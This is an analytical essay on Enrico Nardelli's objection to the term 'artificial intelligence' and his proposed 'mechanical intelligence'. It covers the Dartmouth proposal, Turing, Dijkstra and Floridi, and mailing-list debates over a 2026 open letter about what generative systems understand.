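# Enrico Nardelli's critique of the term "artificial intelligence" and of anthropomorphic language

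## Who Nardelli is and where the disputed term came from

Enrico Nardelli is a professor of informatics (the usual European word for computer science) at the University of Rome Tor Vergata. For several years they have argued that the name "artificial intelligence" (AI) leads people to credit computer systems with abilities they don't have, and they prefer the term "mechanical intelligence". They also object to anthropomorphic language in general, meaning words such as "understands" or "decides" that attribute human capacities or mental states to something non-human. But Nardelli (2026), in *Four reasons to scale back expectations for generative Artificial Intelligence*, also called current generative AI tools extremely useful for routine tasks in areas the user has already mastered.

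Nardelli graduated in electronic engineering in 1983 and did research on algorithms, data structures and databases before turning mainly to education and the social side of computing. *Curriculum Vitae of Enrico Nardelli* (Nardelli, 2024) dates the post at Tor Vergata from 2002. Nardelli was president of Informatics Europe, the association of European university departments and research laboratories in computing, from January 2018 to December 2023, and remains on its board as past president. They also direct the national laboratory "Informatics and School" of CINI, the consortium of Italian universities for informatics. The CV dates this role from November 2019, after about two years as a working group, while the home page *Enrico Nardelli*, last updated in March 2026, counts from the group's founding in March 2017.

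Much of this work has aimed to get informatics taught in schools as a science, not just as practice in using a computer. Since 2014 Nardelli has coordinated Programma il Futuro, a project with the Italian education ministry that has involved about three million pupils. In October 2022 they published *La rivoluzione informatica* (The Informatics Revolution), a book for the general public and policymakers that many of the later articles draw on. Nardelli has a professional stake in how people classify AI, because if AI is part of informatics, enthusiasm for AI is also a reason to teach informatics. That doesn't make the classification wrong, but it helps explain why Nardelli cares so much about it.

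Nardelli considers AI one of the oldest areas of informatics and thinks it is a mistake to treat it as something separate. Nardelli makes the point with a pun in Italian, where the abbreviation for artificial intelligence, IA, matches the first and last letters of *InformaticA*. An English version of the pun appears in the title of Nardelli (2024), *It is written AI, but it reads as informAtIcs*. The definition is hard to fault, since AI systems are programs that run on computers. Nardelli supports it with a historical account that is worth checking.

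### The Dartmouth proposal

According to Nardelli, a group of American pioneers coined the term in 1955, when they asked the National Science Foundation to fund a two-month project at Dartmouth College. The meeting took place in 1956. Early in the request, the applicants assumed that every feature of intelligence could be "so precisely described that a machine can be made to simulate it", and they expected a significant advance from one summer's work. Nardelli finds this naive and, in hindsight, somewhat amusing. Nardelli prefers the closing lines, where the applicants describe the problem as getting a machine to act in ways that we would call intelligent "if a human were so behaving".

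Nardelli accepts this second description. On their reading, it turns "artificial intelligence" into a comparison. We call the machine intelligent because its behaviour resembles ours, knowing that this is an "as-if" and not "the real thing". They complain that people too often forget the qualification.

As Nardelli says, the bold passage appears in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955). It is in the second sentence, though the applicants called it a conjecture. The four applicants were John McCarthy, a mathematician at Dartmouth, Marvin Minsky of Harvard, Nathaniel Rochester of IBM and Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories. They were also confident about hardware. They wrote that the computers of 1955 might be too slow and small to simulate many higher functions of the brain, but that the major obstacle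 was that nobody yet knew how to write programs that took full advantage of them. Their list of topics supports Nardelli's classification fairly well, since programming, the use of language by computers and the complexity of calculations are all part of informatics today. But the list also includes networks of hypothetical neurons, and Rochester was using computers to test a theory of how the brain forms concepts, so the field had roots in brain science as well as in computing.

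Nardelli gets two details wrong. The smaller error, which doesn't affect his argument, is naming the wrong funder. McCarthy and colleagues applied to the Rockefeller Foundation. The Rockefeller Archive Center, which describes their proposal as the first known use of the term, records that they asked for $13,500. The foundation offered $7,500, for five weeks instead of two months, and its officer Robert Morison called the grant "a modest gamble".

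Nardelli's other slip has more bearing on the argument. He quotes the cautious definition as part of the proposal, but it comes from a mailing list that McCarthy drew up afterwards. A widely available retyped copy of the proposal has that list attached at the end. The wording shows that the list came later, since McCarthy refers there to people who "participated in or visited" the summer project. The Computer History Museum catalogues the list as a separate memorandum, McCarthy (1956), *People Interested in the Artificial Intelligence Problem*. Grace Solomonoff also quotes the sentence as part of the proposal in *Ray Solomonoff and the Dartmouth Summer Research Project in Artificial Intelligence, 1956*, a history built largely on one participant's notes, though she adds in a footnote that the sentence is missing from that participant's copy.

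McCarthy wrote the careful sentence about a year after the funding application, for colleagues who already knew the subject, so the applicants did not retract their grand promise within the application itself. Nardelli can still say that McCarthy, who coined the name, described the problem in terms of resemblance almost from the beginning, which is what he needs for his argument.

It is less clear that McCarthy meant what Nardelli takes the sentence to mean. The definition sets a test for behaviour and leaves open whether a machine that passed would be intelligent or only appear so. Nardelli adds the claim that it would not be intelligent. The 1955 text suggests that not all the founders would have agreed. In a paragraph on self-improvement, McCarthy and colleagues discussed what "a truly intelligent machine" would do, with no sign that they meant the phrase figuratively. Elsewhere the wording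 is closer to Nardelli's view. Minsky put quotation marks around "trained" and "goal-seeking" when applying them to a machine, and Shannon wrote of "mechanized intelligence", which is nearly the name Nardelli now proposes.

McCarthy remembered choosing the name for a different reason. He and Shannon had been editing a volume of papers, and Shannon wanted a modest title that didn't mention machine intelligence, for fear of seeming arrogant. They settled on *Automata Studies*. McCarthy found many of the submissions pedestrian, and in *The Dartmouth Conference*, McCarthy (1987) recalled wanting "to nail the flag to the mast" for the summer project. Solomonoff gives another motive, that the new name was neutral and kept the project separate from cybernetics, the study of control and feedback associated with the forceful Norbert Wiener. McCarthy may have had both motives. Allen Newell and Herbert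 Simon, who came to Dartmouth with one of the few working programs, kept using the term "complex information processing" for some years.

McCarthy thought the name won because it expressed the field's long-term goal. This seems to me the most useful fact in the story for judging Nardelli's critique.

The field's founders used "artificial intelligence" to name something they hoped to build, and nobody in 1956 could have mistaken a checkers program for it. Seventy years later, the term is used for products that people use every day, and readers who see it there have no reason to take it as the name of a goal.

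### Cognitive machines

Nardelli's own term for what informatics produces is "cognitive machine". The idea starts from source code, the text that a programmer writes. Someone who knows how to put a list of names in alphabetical order can explain the method in a book, but a reader then has to learn it and carry it out. If the same person writes the method as a program, a computer can carry it out directly. Nardelli calls this "actionable knowledge", meaning knowledge that needs only suitable hardware to act on the world and respond to it. Nardelli made the argument in November 2018, in a report on software source code written with an international group of experts.

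Nardelli then compares computers, which amplify the work of the brain, with the machines of the industrial revolution, which amplified human muscle. In his example, a cognitive machine is to our brain what a car is to our legs. The comparison covers far more than AI. *Strolling through informatics #18* gives examples ranging from programs that sort names and systems that spot ripe fruit or flawed fabric to champion chess programs and ChatGPT (Nardelli, 2025).

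Nardelli clarifies that "cognitive" means only that the functions the machine performs mechanically are analogous to the purely logical and rational processes that people carry out, not that the machine can think like a person. Nardelli adds that even in people, those processes take place in a mind with a body, and it is difficult and sometimes impossible to keep them purely logical.

The term needs that disclaimer because "cognitive" comes from psychology and invites the same misreading as "intelligent". Nardelli's wording is also somewhat inconsistent. In 2024 Nardelli wrote of machines able to "replicate" human logical-rational abilities, which is a stronger claim than analogy, and the 2025 text contains both claims.

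### Large language models and generative AI

The present argument centres on large language models (LLMs), which are programs that predict text. Developers split an enormous collection of writing into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the program predicts each token from those before it. Its predictions depend on many internal numbers, called parameters. After each round of predictions, an automatic procedure adjusts the parameters slightly so that the actual next token would have received a higher probability. After enough rounds, the program can give "Rome" a high probability and "cheese" a very low one after a passage such as "The capital of Italy is". To write, it picks a token, adds it to the passage and repeats the process. Developers usually train the model further, with examples and ratings of good answers, so that it follows instructions instead of just continuing the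 text.

Nardelli describes the way LLMs learn language as essentially statistical, based on how often words appear near one another. This is a fair first approximation, but it makes an LLM sound like a table of word counts. An LLM computes its probabilities from the whole passage it is given, and most long passages have never occurred before, so there is no count to look up.

The account of source code as knowledge that somebody wrote down also fits LLMs poorly. Programmers write the code that trains and runs the model, but not the parameters, and most of what the model can do depends on those. The machine still puts knowledge into action, as Nardelli says, but no person first set that knowledge out step by step, as they would for a sorting program.

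Generative AI is a wider category than LLMs and covers systems that produce text, images or code. Many of these systems combine an LLM with other software that can search the web, run a program, or feed the result back to the model for another attempt. Guido Vetere stressed this in his reply to *Una visione realistica dell'Intelligenza Artificiale* (De Martin, 2026), a mailing-list notice of the open letter that Nardelli helped to promote. He argued that the leading products now differ less in the underlying model than in the software that orchestrates it. A statement that is true of an LLM alone may therefore be false of a product that contains it.

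### The texts and their three claims

Nardelli has developed the critique mostly in short articles and talks:

- **November 2020:** the talk "Si scrive IA, si legge InformaticA", at the annual conference of the Italian Association for Artificial Intelligence.
- **March and April 2023:** the first two articles on ChatGPT and similar systems, a few months after ChatGPT's launch.
- **February 2024:** two articles on terminology, one placing AI within informatics and the other on the expression "artificial intelligence" itself.
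- **February 2025:** the second part of the series "Strolling through informatics", which turns from the discipline's concepts to its effects on society and opens with cognitive machines.
- **May 2026:** the open letter "Una visione realistica dell'Intelligenza Artificiale" (a realistic view of AI), on what generative systems can and cannot do. Nardelli and the data scientist Walter Quattrociocchi presented it at the Chamber of Deputies, according to Fondazione Mondo Digitale's *Understanding AI, without illusions* (2026).

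Across these texts Nardelli makes three claims, often in the same paragraph, that need different kinds of evidence. One is about meaning. He argues that intelligence in the full sense belongs to people, who have bodies and live among others, and that a machine is intelligent only in the "as if" sense. No test of a machine's performance could settle that claim, because the dispute is over what the word should cover.

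Nardelli also holds that these systems are competent with the words that describe the world but not with the world itself, and that they can adapt only to changes their designers anticipated. The claim about understanding is partly conceptual, but the claim about adapting can be tested, and the record of deployed systems can count against it.

Nardelli's claim about effects is that people attribute too much to these machines "partly because of the words we use". Supporting this causal claim requires experiments that change only the wording, or documents showing that the wording misled a policymaker or a school.

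Someone can accept one of these claims and reject another. A system could outperform every human expert while its name still gave schoolchildren a false idea of how it works. Or the systems might understand nothing, and the people who say "AI" all day might already know that. For example, in Attardi and Nardelli (2026), *Re: Una visione realistica dell'Intelligenza Artificiale*, an exchange on the same mailing list, the computer scientist Giuseppe Attardi refused to sign the open letter because he thought its account of the systems was mistaken and partly out of date, but he agreed that people need educating about them.

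## The argument from language for "mechanical intelligence"

Nardelli (2024), in *Artificial or mechanical, that's the question*, made the fullest case against the name. It starts from the phrase "artificial heart". Everyone understands that an artificial heart consists of something other than living tissue and does the job of a heart, so the adjective describes the material and the noun describes the function. Nardelli thinks people hear "artificial intelligence" in the same way. Nardelli doesn't number the steps, but the argument runs roughly like this:

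1. In a phrase like "artificial heart", the adjective describes what the thing consists of and the noun describes what it does.
2. People therefore hear "artificial intelligence" as human intelligence in a different material.
3. Human intelligence has bodily, emotional and artistic dimensions, and the systems have none of these.
4. So the name leads people to credit the systems with more than they have.

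Animals are an awkward case for this argument, since people call dogs and horses intelligent without mistaking them for humans. Nardelli argues that we call an animal intelligent when it has behaved "as if" it were a person, and that seeing the animal keeps us from taking the word literally. With an AI tool, the user sees a result on a screen but not the circuits, and so forgets the "as if".

The objections below are editorial unless they carry a critic's name.

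### Hearts, flowers and animals

The heart example works because an artificial heart does pump blood. An artificial flower only looks like a flower and makes no pollen or seed, while artificial light is real light. English speakers understand all three phrases because they already know the objects, but a newcomer can't tell from the grammar whether artificial intelligence is more like the heart or the flower. Anyone who takes it to be like the flower has already understood the "as if" and doesn't need a new name. Nardelli offers no evidence about how many people understand the phrase each way.

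Oddly, if the systems give the appearance of human intelligence without the substance, as Nardelli believes, they resemble the artificial flower more than the artificial heart, and "artificial" suits them rather well.

A year later, *Strolling through informatics #19* (Nardelli, 2025) reached the same conclusion by arguing that "intelligence" has always meant human intelligence, so adding "artificial" evokes a human mind built out of automata. This version doesn't depend on the heart, but its historical claim is wrong. George Romanes published a book called *Animal Intelligence* in 1882, and Edward Thorndike gave a monograph the same title in 1898. Thorndike timed how long hungry cats took to escape from boxes that opened when they pulled a loop or pressed a lever. The times fell gradually over many trials, which he took as evidence that the cats learned by trial and error and not by reasoning.

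In measuring cats, Thorndike was also correcting pet owners who had read too much into their animals' behaviour, which is the mistake that worries Nardelli. He did so without treating the word "intelligence" as a metaphor, and later research on animal cognition has mostly taken the same approach. If a crow or an octopus can be intelligent in its own way, the word already covers more than human intelligence, and "artificial intelligence" need not suggest a human mind.

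Nardelli could take the better position that intelligence belongs to living things, since animals have bodies and sensations, and many of them have emotions and social lives. That would keep the contrast with machines, but he would have to give up the claim that animals are intelligent only "as if" they were people.

### What the noun brings with it

The argument rests mainly on the claim that we can't use the word "intelligence" without evoking everything that accompanies it in a human being. Nardelli lists the body, through which we know the physical world and which gives us common ground with other people; the emotions, which make deep relationships possible; and the artistic sense. Nardelli calls human intelligence "indissolubly embodied" and the intelligence of cognitive machines completely "disembodied".

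People have all these things, but the word "intelligence" may not refer to them. We don't usually consider a mathematician less intelligent for being cold or unable to draw, and intelligence tests don't measure warmth or taste. Nardelli could answer that the cold mathematician still has a body and learned to count among other people. That is true, and it may matter a great deal for how human intelligence develops, but it doesn't show that people who hear "artificial intelligence" expect the product to have feelings.

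Nardelli is also not quite consistent about whether machines could ever match human intelligence. Nardelli ends the article of 15 February 2025 by promising to discuss features of human intelligence that "appear difficult to achieve through machines". A week later, in *Strolling through informatics #20*, Nardelli (2025) described those features as making human intelligence different from the mechanical kind and "therefore, I believe, impossible to achieve" artificially. The "therefore" needs an argument, because machines could lack these features today and still acquire them later. The critique of the name needs only the weaker claim, since a label can mislead people about present products whatever later ones turn out to do.

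The last step is about cause, and Nardelli's own explanation contains two. One is the "evocative but imprecise" name. The other is that users see the machine's output but not the machine, which would still be the case after a change of name. In *Noosemia*, De Santis and Rizzi (2025) proposed that users ascribe intentions and even an inner life to generative AI because the systems are fluent and it is difficult to see how they work. This is a theory, not an experimental result, but it is a plausible rival to the explanation based on the name. Someone who had never heard the words "artificial intelligence" might still feel that a fluent chatbot was a person.

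### Why "mechanical"

Nardelli prefers "mechanical" because it describes how a machine operates, as when we contrast "mechanical behaviour" with "natural behaviour". He thinks the word would draw attention to the fact that the machine builds new representations on a purely logical-rational plane, without any physical or emotional consideration, in a way that is alien to us. He adds that this doesn't make the machine useless, and that the new name would suit the comparison with industrial machines.

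Nardelli also expects a political benefit. If people thought of these systems as mechanical, they might see more easily that handing public decisions to them is "not a very democratic" idea, since the common good can only emerge from democratic debate. Nardelli suspects that some advocates of government by machine understand this fully and want to empty democracy of its meaning. The argument about democracy doesn't depend on the term "mechanical intelligence", and the term could weaken it, because many people associate machines with impartiality, and someone tired of politicians might find a mechanical judge attractive.

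The most obvious problem with "mechanical intelligence" is that it keeps the word "intelligence". Nardelli writes that "the problem lies in the word 'intelligence'", but he replaces "artificial" instead. By the rule about hearts, the noun describes what the thing does, so "mechanical intelligence" should lead people to think that the machine does what intelligence does, by mechanical means, which is close to the misunderstanding Nardelli wants to prevent.

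The submarine comparison has the same weakness. Nardelli suggests that calling a computer system an artificial intelligence is like calling a submarine an "artificial fish", when "mechanical fish" would be more accurate. But nobody calls a submarine a fish. It has its own noun, so the comparison seems to favour a new noun for AI as well. Nardelli already has one, "cognitive machine", which has the merit of making clear that the system is a machine.

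Nardelli presents the comparison as a paraphrase of a saying attributed to the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra. The original comes from *The threats to computing science*, a talk Dijkstra gave at a conference in Austin in November 1984. He said that Alan Turing had looked for criteria to settle whether machines can think, a question "about as relevant as the question of whether Submarines Can Swim" (Dijkstra, 1984). Dijkstra doesn't mention fish or propose a better name for anything. He means that the question isn't worth a computer scientist's time, and it follows fairly naturally that arguing over whether a machine has real intelligence isn't either.

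Nardelli could have found better support in other parts of the talk, which show that Dijkstra thought names could reflect and spread confusion. Dijkstra complained that the computer industry had done more than its share of misleading the public, and gave the example of a company that advertised "Thought Processors". He also thought that names such as "computer science" reflected a mistaken focus on the hardware.

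Nardelli also appeals to Turing. He writes that "machine intelligence" was Turing's term, that it was widely used in the early days, and that it makes clear that we are dealing with a different kind of intelligence. The phrase doesn't occur in Turing's 1950 essay, *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, where he writes of "thinking machines", but he may well have used it elsewhere. "Mechanical intelligence" is also linked to Turing. *Turing Sources*, a bibliography of his work, lists a volume of his collected papers titled *Mechanical Intelligence*, which was edited by Darrel Ince and published in 1992, almost forty years after Turing's death.

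Turing's views are a bigger problem for Nardelli than Turing's vocabulary. Turing praised his imitation game, in which an interrogator tries to tell a machine from a person by typed questions, for drawing "a fairly sharp line" between a person's physical and intellectual capacities. Nardelli denies that there is such a line. Turing also expected the use of words to change so much by the end of the twentieth century that one could speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted, and this did not alarm him. Jack Copeland's introduction to Turing's essay reports that Turing's friend Robin Gandy remembered it as propaganda for the view that computers were capable of behaviour "which must be accounted as intelligent", not merely described as if it were.

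Turing comes closer to Nardelli on two points. He asked whether machines might do something that should be called thinking but is very different from what a person does, and he called this a very strong objection to his test. He also thought a machine's inability to enjoy strawberries and cream mattered, because it would make it harder for a machine and a person to be friends the way two people can. This is quite close to Nardelli's idea of the body as common ground.

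Turing also observed that when a machine is shown to do what critics said it couldn't, they are unimpressed once they learn the method, because it must be mechanical and so seems to them "really rather base". A name containing "mechanical" would invite the same reaction. Nardelli may welcome that as a corrective to hype, but a listener who concludes from the name that the system is crude has also been misled. The word also suggests predictability, but an LLM can give different answers to the same question.

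People may like Nardelli's alternative terms for opposite reasons. The entry *Artificial intelligence*, on a website about English phrases, recommends distinguishing "machine intelligence" from "human intelligence" because its writer believes that neural networks work in essentially the same way as brains and differ only in scale and complexity. Nardelli, by contrast, takes "machine intelligence" to imply "a different kind" of intelligence.

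### Logical or statistical?

Nardelli's description of "mechanical intelligence" has changed over time. In 2024 Nardelli wrote that a mechanical intelligence "decides in a purely rational way". In February 2025 Nardelli defined its domain as "purely rational analytical-deductive capabilities", meaning the calculation of new data logically implied by existing data. Nardelli expected these capabilities to be unsurpassed soon. A year later, Nardelli described generative systems as essentially statistical, said they lack causal reasoning, and cited a review which found that even the newest "reasoning" models have significant problems reasoning correctly. In March 2026, in *The big illusion is over*, Nardelli (2026) wrote that these systems' main limitation is an inability to represent concepts that abstract from the immediate context, and that it comes from their reliance on statistics instead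 of symbols.

These descriptions are hard to reconcile, because a system can't be purely logical-rational and also bad at logic. The earlier description could reasonably be read as covering cognitive machines in general, including sorting and chess programs, and the later one as covering only generative AI. But the articles of February 2024 were partly a response to generative AI, and the public now takes "AI" to mean mainly that.

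Another possible response is to separate the computation from its result. A computer running an LLM carries out exact arithmetic at every step, so it is certainly mechanical. But exact arithmetic can produce probabilities as well as proofs, and picking a likely next word is not in itself drawing a conclusion from premises. On this reading, the machine can still be called "mechanical" but not "purely rational". The claim that it is alien to emotional considerations must also be partly dropped, because an LLM learns from human writing, which is full of them, and its output reflects this whether or not it feels anything.

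### Intelligence in the reader's brain

A week before the article on "mechanical", Nardelli adapted the saying that beauty is in the eye of the beholder, writing that for cognitive machines "intelligence is in the brain of the reader". The 2026 article repeats the idea about generative systems: "the fact that we perceive them as intelligent is our own projection".

This is partly right. Readers supply a great deal when they make sense of any text, including one that no person wrote. Turing said something similar in 1948, when he called intelligence an "emotional" concept whose application depends partly on the observer, but he was talking about intelligence in general. In his 1950 essay he pointed out that we can't feel other people think either, and that instead of arguing about it we have "the polite convention that everyone thinks". If judging by behaviour is projection, we also project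 onto our colleagues, and are usually right to. Nardelli therefore needs a further reason for saying that the projection fails with machines. Presumably the reason is that they lack a body and understanding, in which case the remark about the reader's brain illustrates his argument without adding evidence for it.

The claim that the intelligence is in the reader's brain also fits some outputs much better than others. A vague but pleasant paragraph may seem intelligent mostly because its reader is generous. A winning chess move doesn't depend on a generous reader, and neither does a computer program that runs correctly when nobody is looking at it. Nardelli agrees that machines have beaten people at board games, and calls their abilities there superior to ours. Those abilities can't be only in the reader's brain. If a machine has only the intelligence that readers attribute to it, then it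 has no mechanical intelligence either.

### The exchange with Giacomo Tesio

In January 2025 Nardelli told the Nexa mailing list, the Italian forum where people later debated the open letter, that "mechanical intelligence" was the more correct term, etymologically too. Nardelli added that we are stuck with "artificial intelligence" at least as long as the centre of world power remains in the United States. The programmer Giacomo Tesio replied the same day, saying Nardelli had not gone nearly far enough.

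Tesio began by noting that an artificial heart replaces a diseased one, and asked what diseased intelligence artificial intelligence replaces and who decides that it is diseased. Tesio argued that the reference to a human faculty confuses people, not the adjective, and that "mechanical intelligence" makes the same reference. Under either name, Tesio argued, the software does not perform the function of intelligence, because it lacks logic and rationality as well as emotions and creativity. It can output a correct definition of number without understanding it, and a programmer can make it give the right number of r's in "strawberry" even though it doesn't know what the number means. Tesio also quoted Dijkstra's sentence about submarines in the original wording.

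Tesio didn't accept that the name was here to stay. People change their language all the time, as they have with words for disability. Software developers renamed the default branch of thousands of projects from "master" to "main" within a few months. Tesio proposed stigmatising, "at least figuratively", anyone who talks of artificial intelligence outside science fiction or who compares people with objects, for example by giving ChatGPT a test designed for students.

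Nardelli (2025) answered, with some irritation, that they had called "artificial heart" a correct expression and had never suggested "mechanical heart" or said that AI replaces a sick intelligence. In speaking of AI, they had used "intelligence" only to mean purely logical-rational capacities, which is very different from what we normally call intelligence. They suspected that Tesio hadn't read the article carefully enough. They also saw no hope of winning the battle over terminology and preferred to fight ones they might win.

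Tesio apologised for reading the passage about the heart too quickly but held to the main objection. The point about disease had been a warning that people who want to build artificial intelligences probably regard biological ones as defective. Tesio argued that logic presupposes mental models and an experience of thinking that one can communicate to others, and that no AI has these. Counting the r's in "strawberry" requires a mind, though not a body, whereas outputting the number 3 requires no intelligence. Adding sensors and motors to an AI would make no difference, because it would still be a machine that executes a program.

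Tesio found the weak point in Nardelli's position. In his reply about logical-rational capacities, Nardelli grants that the systems have a real, if partial, kind of intelligence, but by February 2026 he was writing as though they might not have even that. Tesio's position is more consistent, but its consistency comes from a definition. If counting requires a mind by definition, then a pocket calculator doesn't add, and no machine's performance could ever be evidence otherwise. Nardelli's description of cognitive machines as carrying out functions *analogous* to ours fits the calculator better.

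The two critics both dislike the name "artificial intelligence", but for different reasons, and they also disagree about the body. Nardelli thinks the lack of a body is a large part of what makes machine intelligence different, while Tesio thinks giving the machine a body would make it no more intelligent.

Tesio had a better example of how usage might change than "master" and "main". "Electronic brain" spread before "artificial intelligence" did, Tesio noted, and now makes people laugh. So a popular and misleading name for computers has gone out of use once already, though Tesio gave no evidence that shaming played a part. Nardelli did not take up the suggestion. A month later, in the article on machine intelligence, Nardelli wrote that they had made the proposal "somewhat provocatively", because they didn't think we could really change the way of speaking now. This makes "mechanical intelligence"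 something a teacher might use for one lesson, to make pupils think about the usual name. Most of the objections to it as a permanent replacement matter much less for that limited use.

### Floridi's "agency without intelligence"

Luciano Floridi, an Italian philosopher who has written widely on information and the ethics of AI, suggested a different wording in *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*, a March 2023 editorial in *Philosophy & Technology*. Floridi (2023) is as firm as Tesio that LLMs "do not think, reason or understand". He argues that they process the form of texts statistically to do what we do by working with meaning. Some of his evidence is dated, such as a riddle about Laura's mother's only daughter that ChatGPT got wrong in January 2023, and he noted that such errors tend not to last.

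Floridi's main claim is that we have separated acting successfully from being intelligent. He distinguishes this agency from that of a sea wave, which changes the shore but can't learn to do so better. An AI system can "learn" (his quotation marks) and improve its behaviour, as ChatGPT did through reinforcement learning, a method that adjusts a system according to rewards. Floridi also rejects the comparison of LLMs to parrots, because LLMs recombine what they have absorbed in new ways. He adds that real parrots are intelligent in a way that no AI is.

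Unlike Nardelli, Floridi concedes that these systems have agency and a kind of learning that produces better results. Nardelli wrote in 2024 that cognitive machines lack true learning capability, and in 2026 that generative systems can't correct themselves through experience as an ordinary worker does. But Nardelli keeps the noun "intelligence" and qualifies it, while Floridi withholds it altogether. Floridi's wording therefore avoids the difficulty about hearts and fish, and he would have no reason to change it even if a system kept improving for decades. With Nardelli's "mechanical intelligence", every new success raises the question of how much intelligence the adjective was supposed to take away.

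He also suggests that people over-attribute because every earlier culture met successful, adaptable agency only in animals and people, or in what it took to be gods and spirits, so we have no experience of an agent without a mind. This is a conjecture about human history, but it would explain why people over-attribute in any language, whatever the product is called.

Nardelli's complaint about "intelligence" applies almost unchanged to "agency", because in everyday speech an agent is someone who acts for reasons and can be blamed. Floridi stipulates a less demanding meaning, which readers of a philosophy journal will remember, but a customer whose bank blames a mistake on its "AI agent" has probably never heard of it.

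## What AI systems do, and whether they can be said to understand

Nardelli, Tesio and Floridi disagree about what to call these systems, but all three hold that the systems process the form of language without understanding it. In the open letter of May 2026, Nardelli and Walter Quattrociocchi sought public support for that description.

Fondazione Mondo Digitale summarises the letter as a call for a debate that treats AI as neither a saviour nor a catastrophe. The letter's promoters describe generative systems as statistical models that give plausible and often convincing answers. They add that these systems do not understand "in the human sense" and have no mechanism of their own for checking whether an answer is true.

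Critics on the Nexa mailing list quoted more of the letter's wording soon after De Martin announced it on 7 May, choosing sentences they disliked. In those passages, the promoters acknowledge impressive and unexpected technical results. They write that when the systems seem to reason, the systems are combining patterns from their training data, with no direct access to the world. They call the systems very powerful at reorganising information already in the data, but say the systems do not build models of the world as human beings do. The promoters invite academics in informatics, along with scholars in other fields, to help explain what these technologies are and are not. According to Nardelli, several dozen colleagues had expressed agreement by that evening.

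Some of these statements could turn out to be false. If a system produces something that nobody could get by reorganising its data, or checks its own answers, the promoters are wrong on that point. It is much harder to see what evidence could count against the statements that end with "in the human sense".

### Attardi on understanding

Giuseppe Attardi refused to sign, partly because of that phrase. He argued in the mailing-list thread *Re* that nobody has defined human understanding, so it makes little sense to say that a system lacks it. He also thought the question irrelevant, since the systems certainly work differently from our brains, but what matters is whether they can do the tasks we give them. He objected to a petition that asked the whole academic community to spread one interpretation of a fast-moving technology. He would rather see Europe build a "CERN for AI", a physical research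 centre with substantial funding.

Attardi doesn't quite keep to his own rule. In the same thread he wrote that the literature used for training is rich enough for AI to understand the structure of the world. If "understand" is too vague for Nardelli's denial, the same objection applies to this claim.

Nardelli replied that claims about technology need extensive, robust and reproducible experimental evidence, and that the burden of proof lies with anyone who says the systems do more than predict the next token. That is a reasonable demand for claims about ability, but Nardelli doesn't apply it to their own claims about understanding. No experiment could show that a machine lacks "the sense of words" unless the phrase is defined. When Attardi asked for a better working definition, Nardelli declined to offer one and said it would be difficult, if not impossible.

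The argument over that phrase produced a useful distinction. An LLM represents each token by an embedding, a list of numbers that training adjusts so that tokens with similar uses get similar numbers. Later stages of the model change the list to fit the context, so "bank" in a passage about rivers gets different numbers from "bank" in a passage about loans. Attardi called this a representation of the sense of words. In *Re*, Nardelli accepted it as an attempt to *model* the sense of words, but not as the sense itself. *Re* argued that for people, the sense of a word comes through the body's experience of using and hearing it, although this matters less for technical terms.

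Andrea Bolioli, another member of the list, had raised a related point on 8 May, before this exchange. Tesio had written that an LLM's output is related to its input statistically and not semantically. Bolioli replied that for many researchers the meaning of language is distributional, a matter of which words occur with which. He mentioned Marco Baroni and Alessandro Lenci, whose 2010 paper on the subject later won an award from the Association for Computational Linguistics. Nardelli's distinction is therefore one side of an existing dispute about meaning. The letter's readers might not realize this, since it offers to explain what these technologies really are.

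Guido Vetere, who also refused to sign, thought Attardi was too quick to leave such matters to philosophers. In law, for example, somebody has to guarantee the meaning of a text in advance, and a system's performance does not determine who has the authority to do so. Even if an LLM drafts a faultless contract, a person or company still has to take responsibility for it.

### Tomorrow's weather in Paris

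Vetere's main objection was that Nardelli had confused a part with the whole. Nardelli had written that text-generating platforms are based on LLMs, so whatever they produce comes from LLMs. Vetere compared this to saying that cars move on wheels and therefore *are* wheels.

He illustrated the point by asking Sonnet, one of Anthropic's models, about the next day's weather in Paris. He expected an answer along these lines: Saturday 9 May would be sunny, with a high of 24°C and a 20% chance of rain, and Sunday would be cloudier. No amount of training text contains that forecast. Vetere described the process roughly as follows:

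1. The system classifies the question as a request for a weather forecast and picks a suitable tool, such as an online weather service.
2. It extracts the details that the tool needs, here "Paris" and "tomorrow".
3. Ordinary software calls the service and collects the results.
4. The system passes the results to the LLM, with an instruction to base the answer on them.
5. The LLM writes the reply.

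On this account, statistics affect at most the final phrasing, and the truth of the answer depends on the weather service. Silvia Crafa asked whether one could still say that the platform predicts the service's output as the most probable token, which would make the whole process probabilistic. Vetere conceded that the first two steps are probabilistic but supposed that small separate models carry them out.

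In many current systems the LLM does those steps itself. Developers describe the available tools in text, and the model generates a request in a fixed format, which the surrounding software recognises and runs. Next-token prediction therefore does more than Vetere acknowledged, since it determines whether the system consults the weather service, and in his comparison the LLM would be closer to the driver than to the wheels. His evidence about the inner workings was also indirect. He cited half a million lines of leaked code, but the repository he linked to holds Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which may differ from the software behind a chat window.

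Vetere is still right about the 24 degrees. The number comes from outside the model, so Nardelli's statement that everything the platform produces comes from the LLM is false in this case. The letter's phrase about direct access to the world has a similar problem, because a system that consults a weather service has about as much access to tomorrow's weather as a person who reads the forecast on a phone. Vetere made the general point by noting that most of us did not learn that the earth is round by looking at it or doing experiments.

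### What the hallucination study shows

Nardelli claimed that LLMs are exactly next-token predictors, with accessories that don't change their basic nature. In support, Nardelli cited an OpenAI study, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by Adam Kalai and colleagues (2025), quoting it through a Computerworld article. According to the article's summary, LLMs will always produce plausible falsehoods, even with perfect data. The study itself only partly supports Nardelli's claim.

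Kalai and colleagues compare writing true statements with the easier task of sorting statements into true and false. A model that assigns probabilities to text can also be used for sorting, by accepting statements above some probability threshold and rejecting the rest. They prove that, under certain conditions, the model's rate of false statements is at least about twice its rate of sorting errors. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that would help with the sorting. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a model that has completed only its first stage of training should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

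So far this agrees with the Computerworld summary, but the bound applies to models before further training. Kalai and colleagues also point out that a system can avoid false answers by declining to answer. They say hallucinations persist largely because tests give no credit for "I don't know", which makes guessing the best strategy. Their proof would also hold for a model that didn't produce text by predicting the next word, so it can't show that next-word prediction is what these systems essentially do.

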